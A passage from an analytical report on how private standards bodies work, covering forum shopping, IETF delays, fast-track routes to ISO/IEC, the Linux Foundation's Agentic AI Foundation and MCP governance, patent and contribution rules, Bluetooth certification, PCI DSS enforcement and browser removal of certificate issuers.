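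$$a + b + c + \alpha\,\pi(c) \geq 0$$

Users know how friendly the body is to the sponsor. They adopt an endorsed technology only if they expect to gain from it, given that a body with that $\alpha$ endorsed it. The sponsor therefore wants the friendliest body whose endorsement will still persuade users to adopt the technology.

Suppose $b$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, adoption earns the sponsor 4, and there are no concessions. A fairly attractive technology has $a = -2$. A body with $\alpha = 2$ counts the sponsor's profit double and endorses the technology whenever $b$ is at least −6. The average $b$ among the endorsed cases is 2, just enough to persuade users. The sponsor has an 80% chance of success.

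A weaker technology has $a = -6$. The same friendly body would endorse it whenever $b$ is at least −2. The average $b$ given an endorsement would then be only 4, so users would ignore the endorsement. The sponsor has to go to a stricter body, with $\alpha = 1$, which endorses only when $b$ is at least 2. Users believe that body's endorsement, but the sponsor has a 40% chance of getting it. In the full model, sponsors can also make concessions, and the sponsor of a weak technology makes more of them and chooses a stricter body.

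If this is right, bodies that are friendlier to sponsors should ask them for fewer concessions. To test this, Chiao and colleagues scored each of their 59 bodies from 0 to 4 for friendliness to sponsors, giving one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, approving standards by simple majority and having been founded after 1995. They also scored the concessions each body required, based on its patent licensing terms and whether members had to accept a formal process for settling disputes.

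The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, and the relationship held after the researchers controlled for the technologies each body covered. Bodies that required free patent licences averaged 0.6 on the friendliness score, against 1.6 for the others. Firms also had plenty of choice, since the average body shared its technical field with about 14 others. The relationship was stronger in more crowded fields, which also fits the theory.

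This is decent evidence about which rules tend to occur together, but only indirect evidence of shopping, because the researchers did not observe any sponsor choosing between bodies. The sample is also small, so the 9% of bodies that had a process for settling disputes amounts to about five organisations. The researchers found bodies by following one list to another and could include only those that still existed, and they note that failed consortia may have had different rules. The friendliness score also partly measures a body's age and type. Newer corporate groups might ask for fewer concessions because of who founded them, whether or not any sponsor was comparing them with other bodies.

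WHATWG fits the theory fairly well. The browser makers had products that people already used, so they could work in a group they controlled. A small company with an unknown format would probably gain much less from writing and approving its own standard.

### What commercial stakes did to the IETF

If firms hold out because they want their own design to win, agreement should take longer when more money depends on it. The IETF offered a way to test this because it keeps public archives of its drafts and emails and was active while the Internet became commercial. About half of its participants came from the private sector in 1993, and more than 80% did by 2001. Microsoft and AOL, which were competing in instant messaging, sent proposals to the same working group.

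Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received from 1993 to 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that went through at least one revision. To measure commercial interest, he took the email domains on each group's mailing list over the previous year and calculated the share that belonged to companies. He calls this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then measured the time between the first and last versions of each draft.

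A simple comparison would be misleading, since commercial topics might also be technically harder. Simcoe therefore used a second kind of IETF document as a control. Informational and experimental documents go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same working group, but carry no endorsement, so firms have little reason to fight over them. If commercial participation slowed down both kinds equally, the cause would probably be something other than a fight over the standard. In simplified form, he estimated

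$$T = \alpha S + \beta D + \tau (D \times S) + \text{controls}$$

where $T$ is the time in days, $S$ is 1 for a standard and 0 for a control document, and $D$ is the commercial share in percentage points. The coefficient $\tau$ measures the extra delay that commercial participation brings to standards alone.

His main estimate of $\tau$ was 7.8 days for each percentage point of commercial share. That share grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight months of additional deliberation for a typical standard. The average standard took 774 days, and the average control document took 595. Even without national ballots, then, the average standard took a little over two of the three years that ISO allows.

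Engineers think of network protocols as a stack of layers, with applications at the top and physical hardware at the bottom. Commercial participation slowed standards most near the top, where new products were appearing and new protocols threatened products that companies already sold. Lower down, groups were mostly building on protocols that the IETF had settled before the commercial rush. This suggests that it helps to agree early, before firms have invested much in one approach.

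The estimated effect kept the same direction in further tests, but its size changed. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the estimate fell to 5.4 days per point. He also worried that authors who met resistance might turn a proposed standard into an informational document, which would hide some of the conflict. So he used the wording of the first version, such as how often it said "must" or "shall", to predict whether the authors had meant it to be a standard. This raised the estimate to 12.3 days, with a wide margin of error.

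Simcoe's study does not show that the extra months were wasted. In his model, some delay is worthwhile because the proposals improve as the committee works on them. In earlier drafts, he reported that standards which took longer also received more citations, but that might be because important standards attract both more argument and more citations. He did not measure what a faster decision would have been worth to users.

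The data also do not show whether a consortium would have been faster, because Simcoe's sample contains only IETF drafts. He suggests, plausibly, that the conflict between speed and control may explain the popularity of groups such as the Bluetooth Forum, which a handful of large firms organise. Even a direct comparison of completion times would be hard to interpret, because nobody assigns projects to consortia and formal bodies at random. Founders of a consortium pick partners who already share their interests, so they may finish sooner because the people who would have objected are not there.

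Simcoe thinks the same kind of bargaining could delay other joint efforts, including codes of conduct and certification programmes. He notes that the bigger problem for those efforts may be whether firms comply afterwards.

### Taking a consortium's text to ISO and the IEC

Consortia and formal bodies compete, but they also use each other's work. A special interest group can agree on a specification quickly, while users often give more weight to approval from an established formal body. A sponsor can get some of both advantages by writing the specification in a consortium and then submitting it to a formal body.

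Besides the accelerated route that Office Open XML took, ISO and the IEC offer a lesser kind of document, the Publicly Available Specification, which can record a consensus that an outside group, such as a consortium, has already reached. Yates and Murphy quote the IEC's rules, under which such a document must not conflict with an international standard but may compete with another specification on the same subject. A Publicly Available Specification goes through much less review than a full standard, so a buyer who sees the IEC's name on it could easily overestimate how many people have had a chance to object.

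If the text goes on to become a full standard, the formal body applies at least some of its requirements for balance and consensus, but the consortium has already chosen the text to be considered. Yates and Murphy regard this as a special power to set the agenda, which the traditional process does not give to an unbalanced group. National committees can still reject the text, as they did in the first vote on Office Open XML, but by then they are voting on a finished document backed by a sponsor.

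Some newer bodies have also tried to claim the older principles. In 2012 the IETF, the W3C and three other organisations formed an alliance called OpenStand, apparently to oppose proposals that the International Telecommunication Union, an organisation of governments, should write mandatory standards for the Internet. The five committed to due process, broad consensus, transparency, balance and voluntary adoption of standards. Of the three members that wrote standards, only the much older IEEE, an engineers' institute, had explicit rules to ensure balance.

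## The Linux Foundation model

An open-source foundation looks after software, often together with a specification, whereas a consortium such as the W3C publishes specifications for others to implement. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit named after Linux, an operating system that competing companies develop together. Companies pay for much of the work, but anyone who dislikes how the foundation runs a project may copy the code and continue developing it elsewhere.

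### Working code and written specifications

Web servers show why software and standards are separate. The Linux Foundation's *Joint Development Foundation recognized as an ISO/IEC JTC 1 PAS submitter* (2020) points out that Apache's server is open source and Microsoft's is proprietary, and that engineers tune some servers for speed and others for low-power devices. These servers can all communicate because they follow HTTP, a written standard. If one program suited every machine, people could share it, but a specification is more useful where many makers have to build their own versions, as with video formats or 3D printers.

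A consortium usually writes the specification first. An open-source project writes the code before the specification or alongside it, so engineers can test whether an idea works before they ask competitors to agree on it. An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the code without asking permission. Programmers call a copy that is developed separately from the original a fork.

### How the foundation separates money from code

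The Linux Foundation formed when the Open Source Development Labs merged with the Free Standards Group, which maintained a common specification for Linux systems, so it has worked on written standards as well as code from the start. It now hosts many projects besides Linux, including Kubernetes, which runs software across large groups of machines, and PyTorch, which researchers use to build AI models. One of its sub-foundations, for cloud computing, has nearly 800 members.

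The foundation can set up a directed fund, with its own members, dues and governing board, for a group of related projects. The board decides how to spend the money and which projects to admit. Each project has its own technical leaders and a charter that sets out their powers.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to other software, is one such project. Legally, it is a "series", or separate compartment, of a company called LF Projects, whose policies cover the use of trade marks. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write and license it to everyone, on terms described in the next section. A contributor who leaves can therefore take the code but has no automatic right to the name.

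### A fast route to ISO and the IEC

Starting a standards body from scratch is slow. By the Linux Foundation's account, the founders' lawyers can spend hundreds of hours negotiating over patents, copyright and voting rules. Then somebody has to register a non-profit, open bank accounts and collect fees. The engineers often don't start work until a year after someone had the idea.

The Joint Development Foundation, which joined the Linux Foundation in 2019, replaces most of this with standard terms. A project's founders choose among them for copyright, patents, source code and governance, and the project becomes an entity within an existing non-profit. The Linux Foundation calls this a "standards organization in a box" and claims that it takes days and needs no initial funding. The Linux Foundation is promoting its own service, but the saving is plausible because lawyers do not have to rewrite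 the same clauses for each group.

In May 2020 the Joint Development Foundation gained the right to submit specifications to the ISO and IEC joint committee on information technology. The committee's procedure is named after the Publicly Available Specification, the lesser kind of document described earlier, but it produces a full international standard. Once an outside body has met a long list of criteria, it can submit finished specifications for national bodies to vote on. *Summary JTC1 PAS process within ISO*, a guide by ToIP, another Linux Foundation project, lists a 12-week ballot and an 8-week translation period, so the process takes a minimum of about 20 weeks.

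OpenChain was the first specification to take this route. It sets requirements for how a company ensures it complies with open-source licences, and is closest to a management-system standard. SPDX followed a month later, according to TFIR's *SPDX 2.2 Is The Second ISO/IEC JTC 1 Submission From JDF*. SPDX is a format for listing the components of a piece of software, with their origins, licences and security information.

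| | OpenChain | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | In use since late 2016 | Ten years of development by the time of publication |
| Submission | May 2020 | June 2020 |
| Announcement as an international standard | ISO/IEC 5230, 15 December 2020 | ISO/IEC 5962, 9 September 2021 |
| Time from submission | About 7 months | About 15 months |

Both approvals took much less than the three years that ISO and the IEC normally allow. But that time was counted only from the arrival of a finished text, so the route shortens approval without shortening the work of writing a standard worth approving. OpenChain took about four years from its first release to international status, and the Linux Foundation's *SPDX Becomes Internationally Recognized Standard for Software Bill of Materials* (2021) describes a decade of collaboration behind SPDX.

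The national bodies also seem to have changed little in OpenChain. According to its foreword, the ISO/IEC text was prepared by the Joint Development Foundation under the foundation's own editorial rules. According to the OpenChain Project (2020), any company that already met OpenChain 2.0 automatically met the new standard, so the review can't have added a requirement that such a company would fail.

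Sponsors still had good reasons to seek the extra approval. A purchasing department can put an ISO/IEC number in a contract more easily than the name of an industry project. Under World Trade Organization rules, member countries are also expected to align their national standards with international ones, and the OpenChain Project (2020) cited this as a way for a specification to spread.

Neither case tested what happens when companies disagree strongly. Office Open XML also reached the national bodies as a finished text, and they rejected it at the first ballot. Few companies lose business because everyone uses the same format for a list of components. A specification that might delay a competitor's product would probably meet more resistance, even if the procedure allowed a quick vote.

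### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025 as a directed fund for software that AI agents use. It began with three projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which it had released in November 2024. A company with a database writes a small program, called a server, that offers the database through MCP. Any AI application that supports the protocol can then use the database. Connecting five applications to 100 tools could otherwise take 500 separate connectors, one for each pair. A common protocol reduces that to 105 implementations, one for each application and each tool.

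Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, contributed goose, a framework for building agents. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for describing to coding agents, in a text file, how a software project works. By then, more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted AGENTS.md.

MCP was already widely used before a neutral body governed it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported it, and the Model Context Protocol blog (2025) reported 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure above 400 million. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so these figures are a better measure of growth than of how many people use MCP.

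The Agentic AI Foundation's membership grew quickly. On 24 February 2026 it announced 97 new members, for a total of 146 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The new members included JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. By 22 October the foundation had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the foundation accepted four more projects that day, for a total of ten.

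A member's benefits depend on how much it pays. The Agentic AI Foundation lists these rates for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation; others pay more.

| Tier | Dues | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each; limited to eight members and now full |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | No guaranteed seat |
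| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No seat and no vote |

The eight Platinum members at the launch were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An executive from Shopify took the Gold seat in January 2026, and David Nalley of AWS became chair the following month. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology joined in October as an Associate. It can take part in the work but has no vote.

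### Whether money buys technical control

Soon after the launch, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a W3C mailing list that the tiers looked like "a pay for access model" (quoted in Cornejo's reply, *Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). The foundation answers that the board controls the money while each project keeps full control of its technical direction.

The written rules of the Model Context Protocol project reserve no seats for companies. Maintainers, who have authority over parts of the project, get their posts as individuals for demonstrated expertise, and the posts do not belong to their employers. Two lead maintainers have the final say and can veto any decision. They also appoint and remove the core maintainers, who steer the specification.

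Even so, companies in the top tier, Platinum, employ at least five of the eight people who hold these posts. The two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have a veto, and both work for Anthropic, which invented the protocol. Of the six other core maintainers, Paul Carleton also works for Anthropic, Nick Cooper for OpenAI and Clare Liguori for AWS.

Anthropic's employees can't rewrite the project's rules alone. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of LF Projects. But only a lead maintainer can propose one, so nobody else can start a change that would reduce the lead maintainers' power. The lead maintainers also choose who votes, which makes the two-thirds requirement a weaker check on them.

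Anthropic has this influence because its engineers created the protocol and it still pays people to work on it, not because of dues. Another company can also gain influence by contributing work. Liguori, for example, took part in MCP's design discussions before she became a core maintainer in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). Rewarding contribution this way is fair in one sense, but a company that can assign a senior engineer to a shared project has an advantage over a university or a small charity.

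Dues have a more direct effect on which projects get in. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that the board appointed a Technical Committee made up of one representative from each of the eight Platinum member companies. The committee, whose meetings anyone can watch, sets the requirements for new projects and reviews the proposals.

All three original projects came from Platinum members. Of the four that joined in October, two came from Platinum members (OpenAI and Anthropic), one from a Gold member (Alibaba) and one from a Silver member (Hugging Face). This may only show that the companies that write such software are also the ones that join. Still, the committee's membership is hard to reconcile with a strict claim that money buys no technical control.

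Even at the board level, price is only part of the explanation. The foundation began with 18 Gold members and announced 18 more in February. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reported another four in May, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added three in August, and seven more joined in October. If none has left, there are 50. At the listed rates, they would together pay $10 million for a shared seat, while the eight Platinum members would pay $2.8 million for eight seats. A company that wants a guaranteed seat today can't buy one unless a founder gives one up.

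Neutral ownership seems to make it easier for rivals to work together. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly released an extension that lets MCP tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley credits MCP's move to the foundation for this collaboration, but he chairs the foundation's board. OpenAI had also adopted MCP before the foundation existed, so the two companies might have released the extension anyway.

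### Compatibility standards with some security rules

The foundation mainly produces compatibility standards and tools for using them. OpenAI describes it as a home for "agent interoperability standards", and the two contributions it received from AI developers in October fit that description. Open Responses, from OpenAI, lets developers switch between companies' models without rewriting much code. Agent Skills, from Anthropic, is a common format for packaging instructions and scripts for agents.

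Some parts of MCP also limit harm. Online services usually require a developer to register an application, so each side knows something about the other. MCP lets applications and servers connect without having met before, and an attacker can exploit this to trick a user into granting access. The maintainers have worked on better ways to identify applications and on tests of whether software follows the specification. The July 2026 release tightened authentication (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*).

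These rules mostly protect the companies and people who use MCP. A firm that ignores them risks losing customers, so it has a commercial reason to comply. The rules do much less to protect the people covered by this report's narrow sense of AI safety. An agent could follow the whole protocol while helping someone attack a hospital's network, because MCP specifies how the agent connects to its tools but not what it may do with them.

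Two of the October projects deal with sandboxes, the simulated environments in which developers train and run agents. As Deutscher describes them, both are mainly conveniences for developers rather than safety measures. OpenEnv, from Hugging Face, makes it easier to change training systems. OpenSandbox, from Alibaba, helps developers manage sandboxes and connect the agents inside to external applications, which makes it easier for an agent to reach beyond its sandbox.

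The foundation could still move towards safety standards. Its executive director, Mazin Gilbert, says members are asking who is accountable when an agent acts for them, and it has working groups on "security and privacy" and on "governance, risk and regulatory alignment". So far these groups' job is to make proposals to the board and the Technical Committee. If they produce a rule that limits what a member may release, the foundation will have to deal with members who would rather leave than comply.

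### Leaving with the code, and leaving a rule

The right to fork protects users against a bad steward. If a foundation neglected a program or ran it for the benefit of one company, the contributors could copy the code and continue under another name. That possibility gives the foundation a reason to listen to them, even if nobody ever leaves. If contributors do leave and their version is worse, their own software suffers.

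This protection is weaker for a protocol than for an ordinary program. A copy of MCP with a different message format could not connect to the about 10,000 servers that existed at the end of 2025, and a copy with the same format would work but give users little reason to switch. Leaving would probably work only if several of the largest applications moved together, as the browser makers did when they set up WHATWG. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot could do that but a small toolmaker could not, so the option to leave mainly protects the foundation's largest members.

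When a developer abandons a safety rule, other people bear the consequences. Suppose a foundation published a specification that required developers to test each new model for its ability to help with cyber attacks, and to hold back any model that failed. If the specification had the same licence as MCP, a developer could legally copy it, delete that requirement and follow the rest. The developer's model would run as well as before and connect to the same tools, and it might reach customers sooner.

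Suppose, for illustration, that the test costs the developer $10 million, saves it $2 million in damage to its own business and saves everyone else $50 million. If the developer drops the test, it gains $8 million and everyone else loses $50 million, a net loss of $42 million. The people harmed can't respond with their own fork, because most of them never used the model.

Some safety rules will be badly written, and dropping one of those may do no harm. If the test caught nothing, the developer would be right to save the $10 million. But dropping a useful test also saves money, and the developer can give the same public explanation in either case. When users abandon a program, their departure is some evidence that it was badly run, but it is much harder to tell whether a developer abandoned a costly safety rule because the rule was bad.

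The foundation would still control the standard's name. It could bar a developer that had dropped the test from using its trade mark, but that would matter only if a customer, an insurer or a government required the mark.

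## Norms written as contracts

A private body has no legal power to punish a firm that ignores its rules, but it can put those rules into a contract that gives the firm something it needs, such as a patent licence, the ability to take card payments or a place on a browser's list of trusted companies. A firm that breaks the rules then risks losing that benefit.

### Patents in a standard

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention. If nobody can implement a standard without the invention, the patent is "essential", and its owner could charge every firm that adopts the standard.

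A patent owner can charge more once a committee has chosen its design and manufacturers have committed to it, a problem economists call hold-up. Suppose two designs work equally well, but the unpatented one costs 10 cents more per device. While the committee is still choosing, the patent owner can't charge more than 10 cents a device. Once manufacturers have tooled up for the patented design, and switching would cost them $2 a device, the owner can demand nearly $2.

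A disclosure rule obliges members to reveal essential patents while the committee can still pick another design. Under the W3C's patent policy (2004), each new stage of a draft includes a request for disclosures. A member must disclose a patent if someone who received the request actually knows of it and believes it is essential. Members don't have to search their files, which makes the duty easy to meet but means that a large company can overlook its own patents. The Web Standards Project, a group of web developers, complained that an earlier draft of the policy would let a member sabotage a standard simply by applying for a patent. It wanted to bar members who broke the disclosure rules from working groups for at least two years.

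Disclosing a patent does not settle the price of a licence. Many standards bodies ask patent owners to promise licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which stops an owner from shutting out a competitor, but firms can still disagree about what is reasonable. The promise can also have exceptions. The general manager of the Bluetooth SIG signed a patent letter to the IEEE, on a 2001 form, under which an owner could refuse a licence to a company it was fighting in court over patents, and could demand a licence in return for its own.

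A royalty-free promise matters most to people who give software away, because they have no income per copy from which to pay a royalty. An earlier draft of the W3C's patent policy had allowed both royalty-free and paid licences. The W3C dropped the paid option after objections from independent developers, the open-source community and many of its own members, according to InternetNews' *W3C Removes RAND From Patent Policy*. Daniel Weitzner, who chaired the group that wrote the policy, said in Computerworld's *W3C seeks royalty-free standards* that people had been less willing to put effort into work if one company would collect the money.

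A W3C member company takes on the duty to license patents royalty-free only when it joins a working group. It can leave within 90 days of the first public draft without having to license anything. If it stays, it has 150 days from that draft to name any patents it refuses to license, and it gets more time for material the group adds later. It must license any other patents essential to the standard free of charge to anyone in the world, for the life of the patents, even if it later leaves. A patent owner may suspend the licence of a company that sues it over patents essential to a W3C standard.

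These terms can't bind a company that never joined the group. If such a company has an essential patent and wants royalties, the W3C convenes an advisory group, which may propose designing around the patent, closing the working group or withdrawing the standard. As a last resort, the advisory group can propose accepting the patent on other terms.

### Signing for a contribution

Open-source projects face a similar risk with copyright, because a contributor may submit code that belongs to somebody else. In the early 2000s the company SCO Group claimed that Linux contained its code without permission. Brown explains in *Zack's Kernel News* that changes to Linux passed through several people before they reached Linus Torvalds, its creator, so it was hard to prove where a given line had come from.

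LinuxDevices' *Linux kernel hackers must now sign patches* (2004) reported that in May 2004 the Linux developers began requiring a sign-off on every contribution. Contributors accept the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin* (2004) by adding a line with their name. They certify that they wrote the code, or based it on suitably licensed work, and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence. Maintainers can reject unsigned contributions.

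The certificate discourages people from submitting code they have no right to share, and it records who vouched for which code. It doesn't verify that contributors have the rights they claim. If a contributor lied, the maintainers might still have to remove the code, but they would know whom to ask about it.

### A name that depends on a test

A certification mark is a name or logo that its owner licenses only for products that meet a standard. For example, a consortium called the Bluetooth Special Interest Group (SIG) owns the name and logo of Bluetooth, the short-range radio link in headphones and phones. According to Bluetooth SIG's *Trademark Licenses & Qualification Requirements by Product Scenario*, a company that wants to use them must join, sign a licence and put its product through qualification, the SIG's procedure for showing that the product follows the specification. A company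 that puts its own brand on someone else's product needs its own licence.

Leaving the logo off the box does not get a manufacturer out of these requirements. Bluetooth SIG's *Do I need to be a member if I sell Bluetooth enabled* says that only members can receive the SIG's patent and copyright licence, and that they must comply with it whether or not they use the name. It also tells any company that sells Bluetooth products as its own to join and complete qualification. A manufacturer that doesn't join therefore has no licence from the SIG for the patents in the technology, and risks being sued as well as losing the logo.

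Bluetooth SIG's *Trademark License Enforcement Program* (2024) has existed since 2014 and was in its sixth version by July 2024, which suggests that some companies use the name without qualifying their products. Most manufacturers have a reason to comply even without enforcement, since customers tend to return headphones that won't connect.

Qualification covers only part of a product. Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Trademark License Agreement* (2019) defines the compliant portions as those that implement the specification, have passed qualification and fall within the scope of the patent licence. Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Patent/Copyright License Agreement* (2016) excludes applications and user interfaces from that scope. The mark is therefore evidence that two devices can connect, but provides little information about what they do once connected.

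A body that controlled patents that firms needed could, in principle, make a safety test a condition of the licence. Firms would then take the test to get the benefits of compatibility. The W3C gave up this option when it chose free licences, because its policy forbids patent owners from placing other restrictions on a licensee's behaviour. Open-source foundations have usually given it up too, since anyone may already use the code.

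### Card payments: from network to bank to merchant

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) requires shops and websites that accept cards to protect the card data they handle. A thief who steals the data can harm cardholders and their banks, so a careless shop does not bear all the harm it causes. Mastercard, American Express and other card companies set up a private body, the PCI Security Standards Council, in 2006 to write the standard.

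The PCI Security Standards Council cannot fine anyone. Its *PCI DSS provides a common data security standard across all payment brands* (2012) answers a question about penalties by referring merchants to the card companies. A card company has a contract with an acquiring bank, which processes payments for merchants, and the bank has a contract with each merchant. If a merchant breaks the standard, the card company can fine the bank. The bank may then recover the money from the merchant, as Retail Minded, a trade site for shopkeepers, explains.

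The bank also collects evidence that merchants comply. Merchants with fewer transactions can fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Larger ones need a report from an assessor accredited by the council, according to DECTA's *How Visa and Mastercard Ensure Compliance for Acquirers and Issuers*.

The card companies' penalties are mostly confidential. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites industry sources that put them at $5,000 to $100,000 a month. The University of Virginia warns its departments that fines start at $25,000 for each card type and that the university could lose the ability to take cards after a breach. The university in turn enforces its own rules on departments, and a central office can shut down the card account of a department that breaks them.

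Compliance is nevertheless poor. Park and Hastings take their figures from Verizon, whose security business regularly reports on the standard. Full compliance fell from 43.4% of organisations in 2020 to 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023. Park and Hastings treat the 2023 figure as a temporary dip while firms prepared for a new version of the standard, and use the 2022 figure instead. Since these figures count only full compliance, they don't show whether the other firms missed one requirement or most of them.

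Park and Hastings conclude that stronger enforcement goes with better compliance. They compare the 32% with 92% for HIPAA, the American law on health data, and 87% for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. But nobody measured those two rates. Park and Hastings calculated them from the number of fines:

$$\text{success rate} = 1 - 10{,}000 \times \frac{\text{fines}}{\text{organisations}}$$

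The 87% for GDPR comes from dividing the 493 fines in 2022 by about 36.7 million organisations, multiplying by 10,000 and subtracting the result from 1. The multiplier is arbitrary. Using 1,000 would give 99%, and using 100,000 would give a negative number. If a regulator never fined anyone, the result would be 100%. The 70% for NIS2, a European cybersecurity law, is a projection of how many member states would have written it into national law, so it doesn't measure firms' behaviour either. The comparison can't show that tougher penalties work.

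Their account of the bank's incentives is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on these numbers. A bank that punishes a merchant may lose that merchant to another bank. The largest fine they report is $1.2 million a year, which a very large company would hardly notice, and a merchant can keep taking cards while it pays.

There is less evidence on whether the standard prevents breaches. Park and Hastings cite earlier studies that found it reduced card fraud. Well-known breaches at non-compliant firms don't by themselves show that it works. According to PCI Compliance Cost's *Maximum fine*, an anonymous web page and therefore a weak source, the retailer TJX was not compliant when thieves took at least 45.6 million card numbers in 2006–07, and it later paid Visa $41 million. But if only a third of firms comply fully, about two-thirds of breached firms would be non-compliant even if the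 standard made no difference. A useful test would compare the breach rates of compliant and non-compliant firms.

### Website certificates: from ballot to removal

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the site belongs to the bank. The site presents a certificate, a digital document in which an issuer (also called a certificate authority) vouches for the site's identity. Each browser relies on a list of trusted issuers, called a root store. An issuer on the list can generally vouch for any website, so one careless issuer endangers people who have never heard of it. The rules for issuers are therefore a safety standard.

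The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, writes those rules. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and more than half of those cast by browser makers and other software suppliers to pass. Abstentions don't count towards either share. Website owners, who buy the certificates, have no voting category of their own.

Browsers make the Forum's rules binding. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires each issuer in Chrome's root store to follow the latest version of the rules, pass a full audit at least once a year, and publicly report every failure, however small. Since 15 June 2026, issuers have also had to record each certificate in a public log before issuing it, so outsiders can look for certificates that should not exist. If an issuer falls short, Google may restrict its certificates or remove it from the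 store.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, hosts many of these reports on Bugzilla, its public tracker. In a 2026 report, the Spanish issuer Firmaprofesional disclosed that seven of its certificates broke a Chrome rule, and accepted that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from that part of its business after 30 September.

#### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate issuer whose customers included the Dutch government. An intruder created the first false certificate on its servers on 10 July 2011, and investigators eventually counted 531. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reports that someone used one of them to intercept traffic from Google users in Iran at 298,140 internet addresses.

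DigiNotar had found and cancelled some of the false certificates six weeks before Mozilla acted, but had not told Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's browser add-ons website. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives this silence as one reason for removing the company entirely. The other reasons were that nobody knew how many false certificates existed and that attackers were already using them. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued for official services. The government then audited the company and withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

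Earlier that year another issuer, Comodo, had also wrongly issued certificates, but it told Mozilla at once and stayed on the list. This difference in treatment gives issuers a reason to report their mistakes.

A reader commenting on Mozilla's announcement objected that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner, and that innocent customers of DigiNotar would suffer. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. His answer is reasonable when one browser among several removes a company, but weaker when all the main browsers do, as Mozilla understood was happening.

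#### Symantec and Entrust

In 2018, Chrome stopped trusting certificates issued by Symantec, a large American security company. AppViewX's *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority* says Google had found multiple cases where certificates were improperly issued. DigiCert, another issuer, says in *The Entrust Distrust* that it helped thousands through the change. Symantec's many customers evidently did not protect it from removal.

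On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Google, 2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. The Forum's rules and the public reports had allowed Google to build a case from a long series of smaller failures, rather than from a single disaster as with DigiNotar.

Google also found a less disruptive way to remove an issuer. Certificates that Entrust issued up to 11 November 2024 kept working until they expired, which gave website owners time to switch to one of many other issuers. This makes the threat of removal more credible, because carrying it out does less damage to bystanders. The ban did not cover Chrome on iPhones, where Apple's policies prevent Google from using its own list. In a public mailing-list notice, *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in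 the Chrome Root Store* (2024), Ryan Dickson of Google wrote that the decision was firm but that Entrust might be able to regain trust.

In May 2025 Google announced the same treatment for certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, and Netlock, a Hungarian one. The notice, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, repeated almost word for word the reasons Google had given for Entrust.

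#### Shorter certificates

A certificate records what was true on the day of issue. If a domain later changes hands, or a thief steals the site's key, browsers may keep accepting the certificate from the wrong party until it expires. Issuers can cancel certificates early, but browsers don't always receive the cancellation in time. Shorter lifetimes limit the damage but require more frequent renewals.

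CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 39 months to 825 days. A further cut, proposed in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), failed with 11 issuers in favour, 20 against and 2 abstaining. Only 35% of the votes cast were in favour, far short of the required two-thirds. The limit had nonetheless come down to 398 days by 2025.

An Apple employee proposed the next reduction, with support from Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo. After more than two months of discussion, the Forum voted from 4 to 11 April 2025. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists 25 issuers in favour, none against and 5 abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the schedule:

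| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before the change | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Website owners who now renew about once a year will have to renew about eight times a year, so most will need software to do it.

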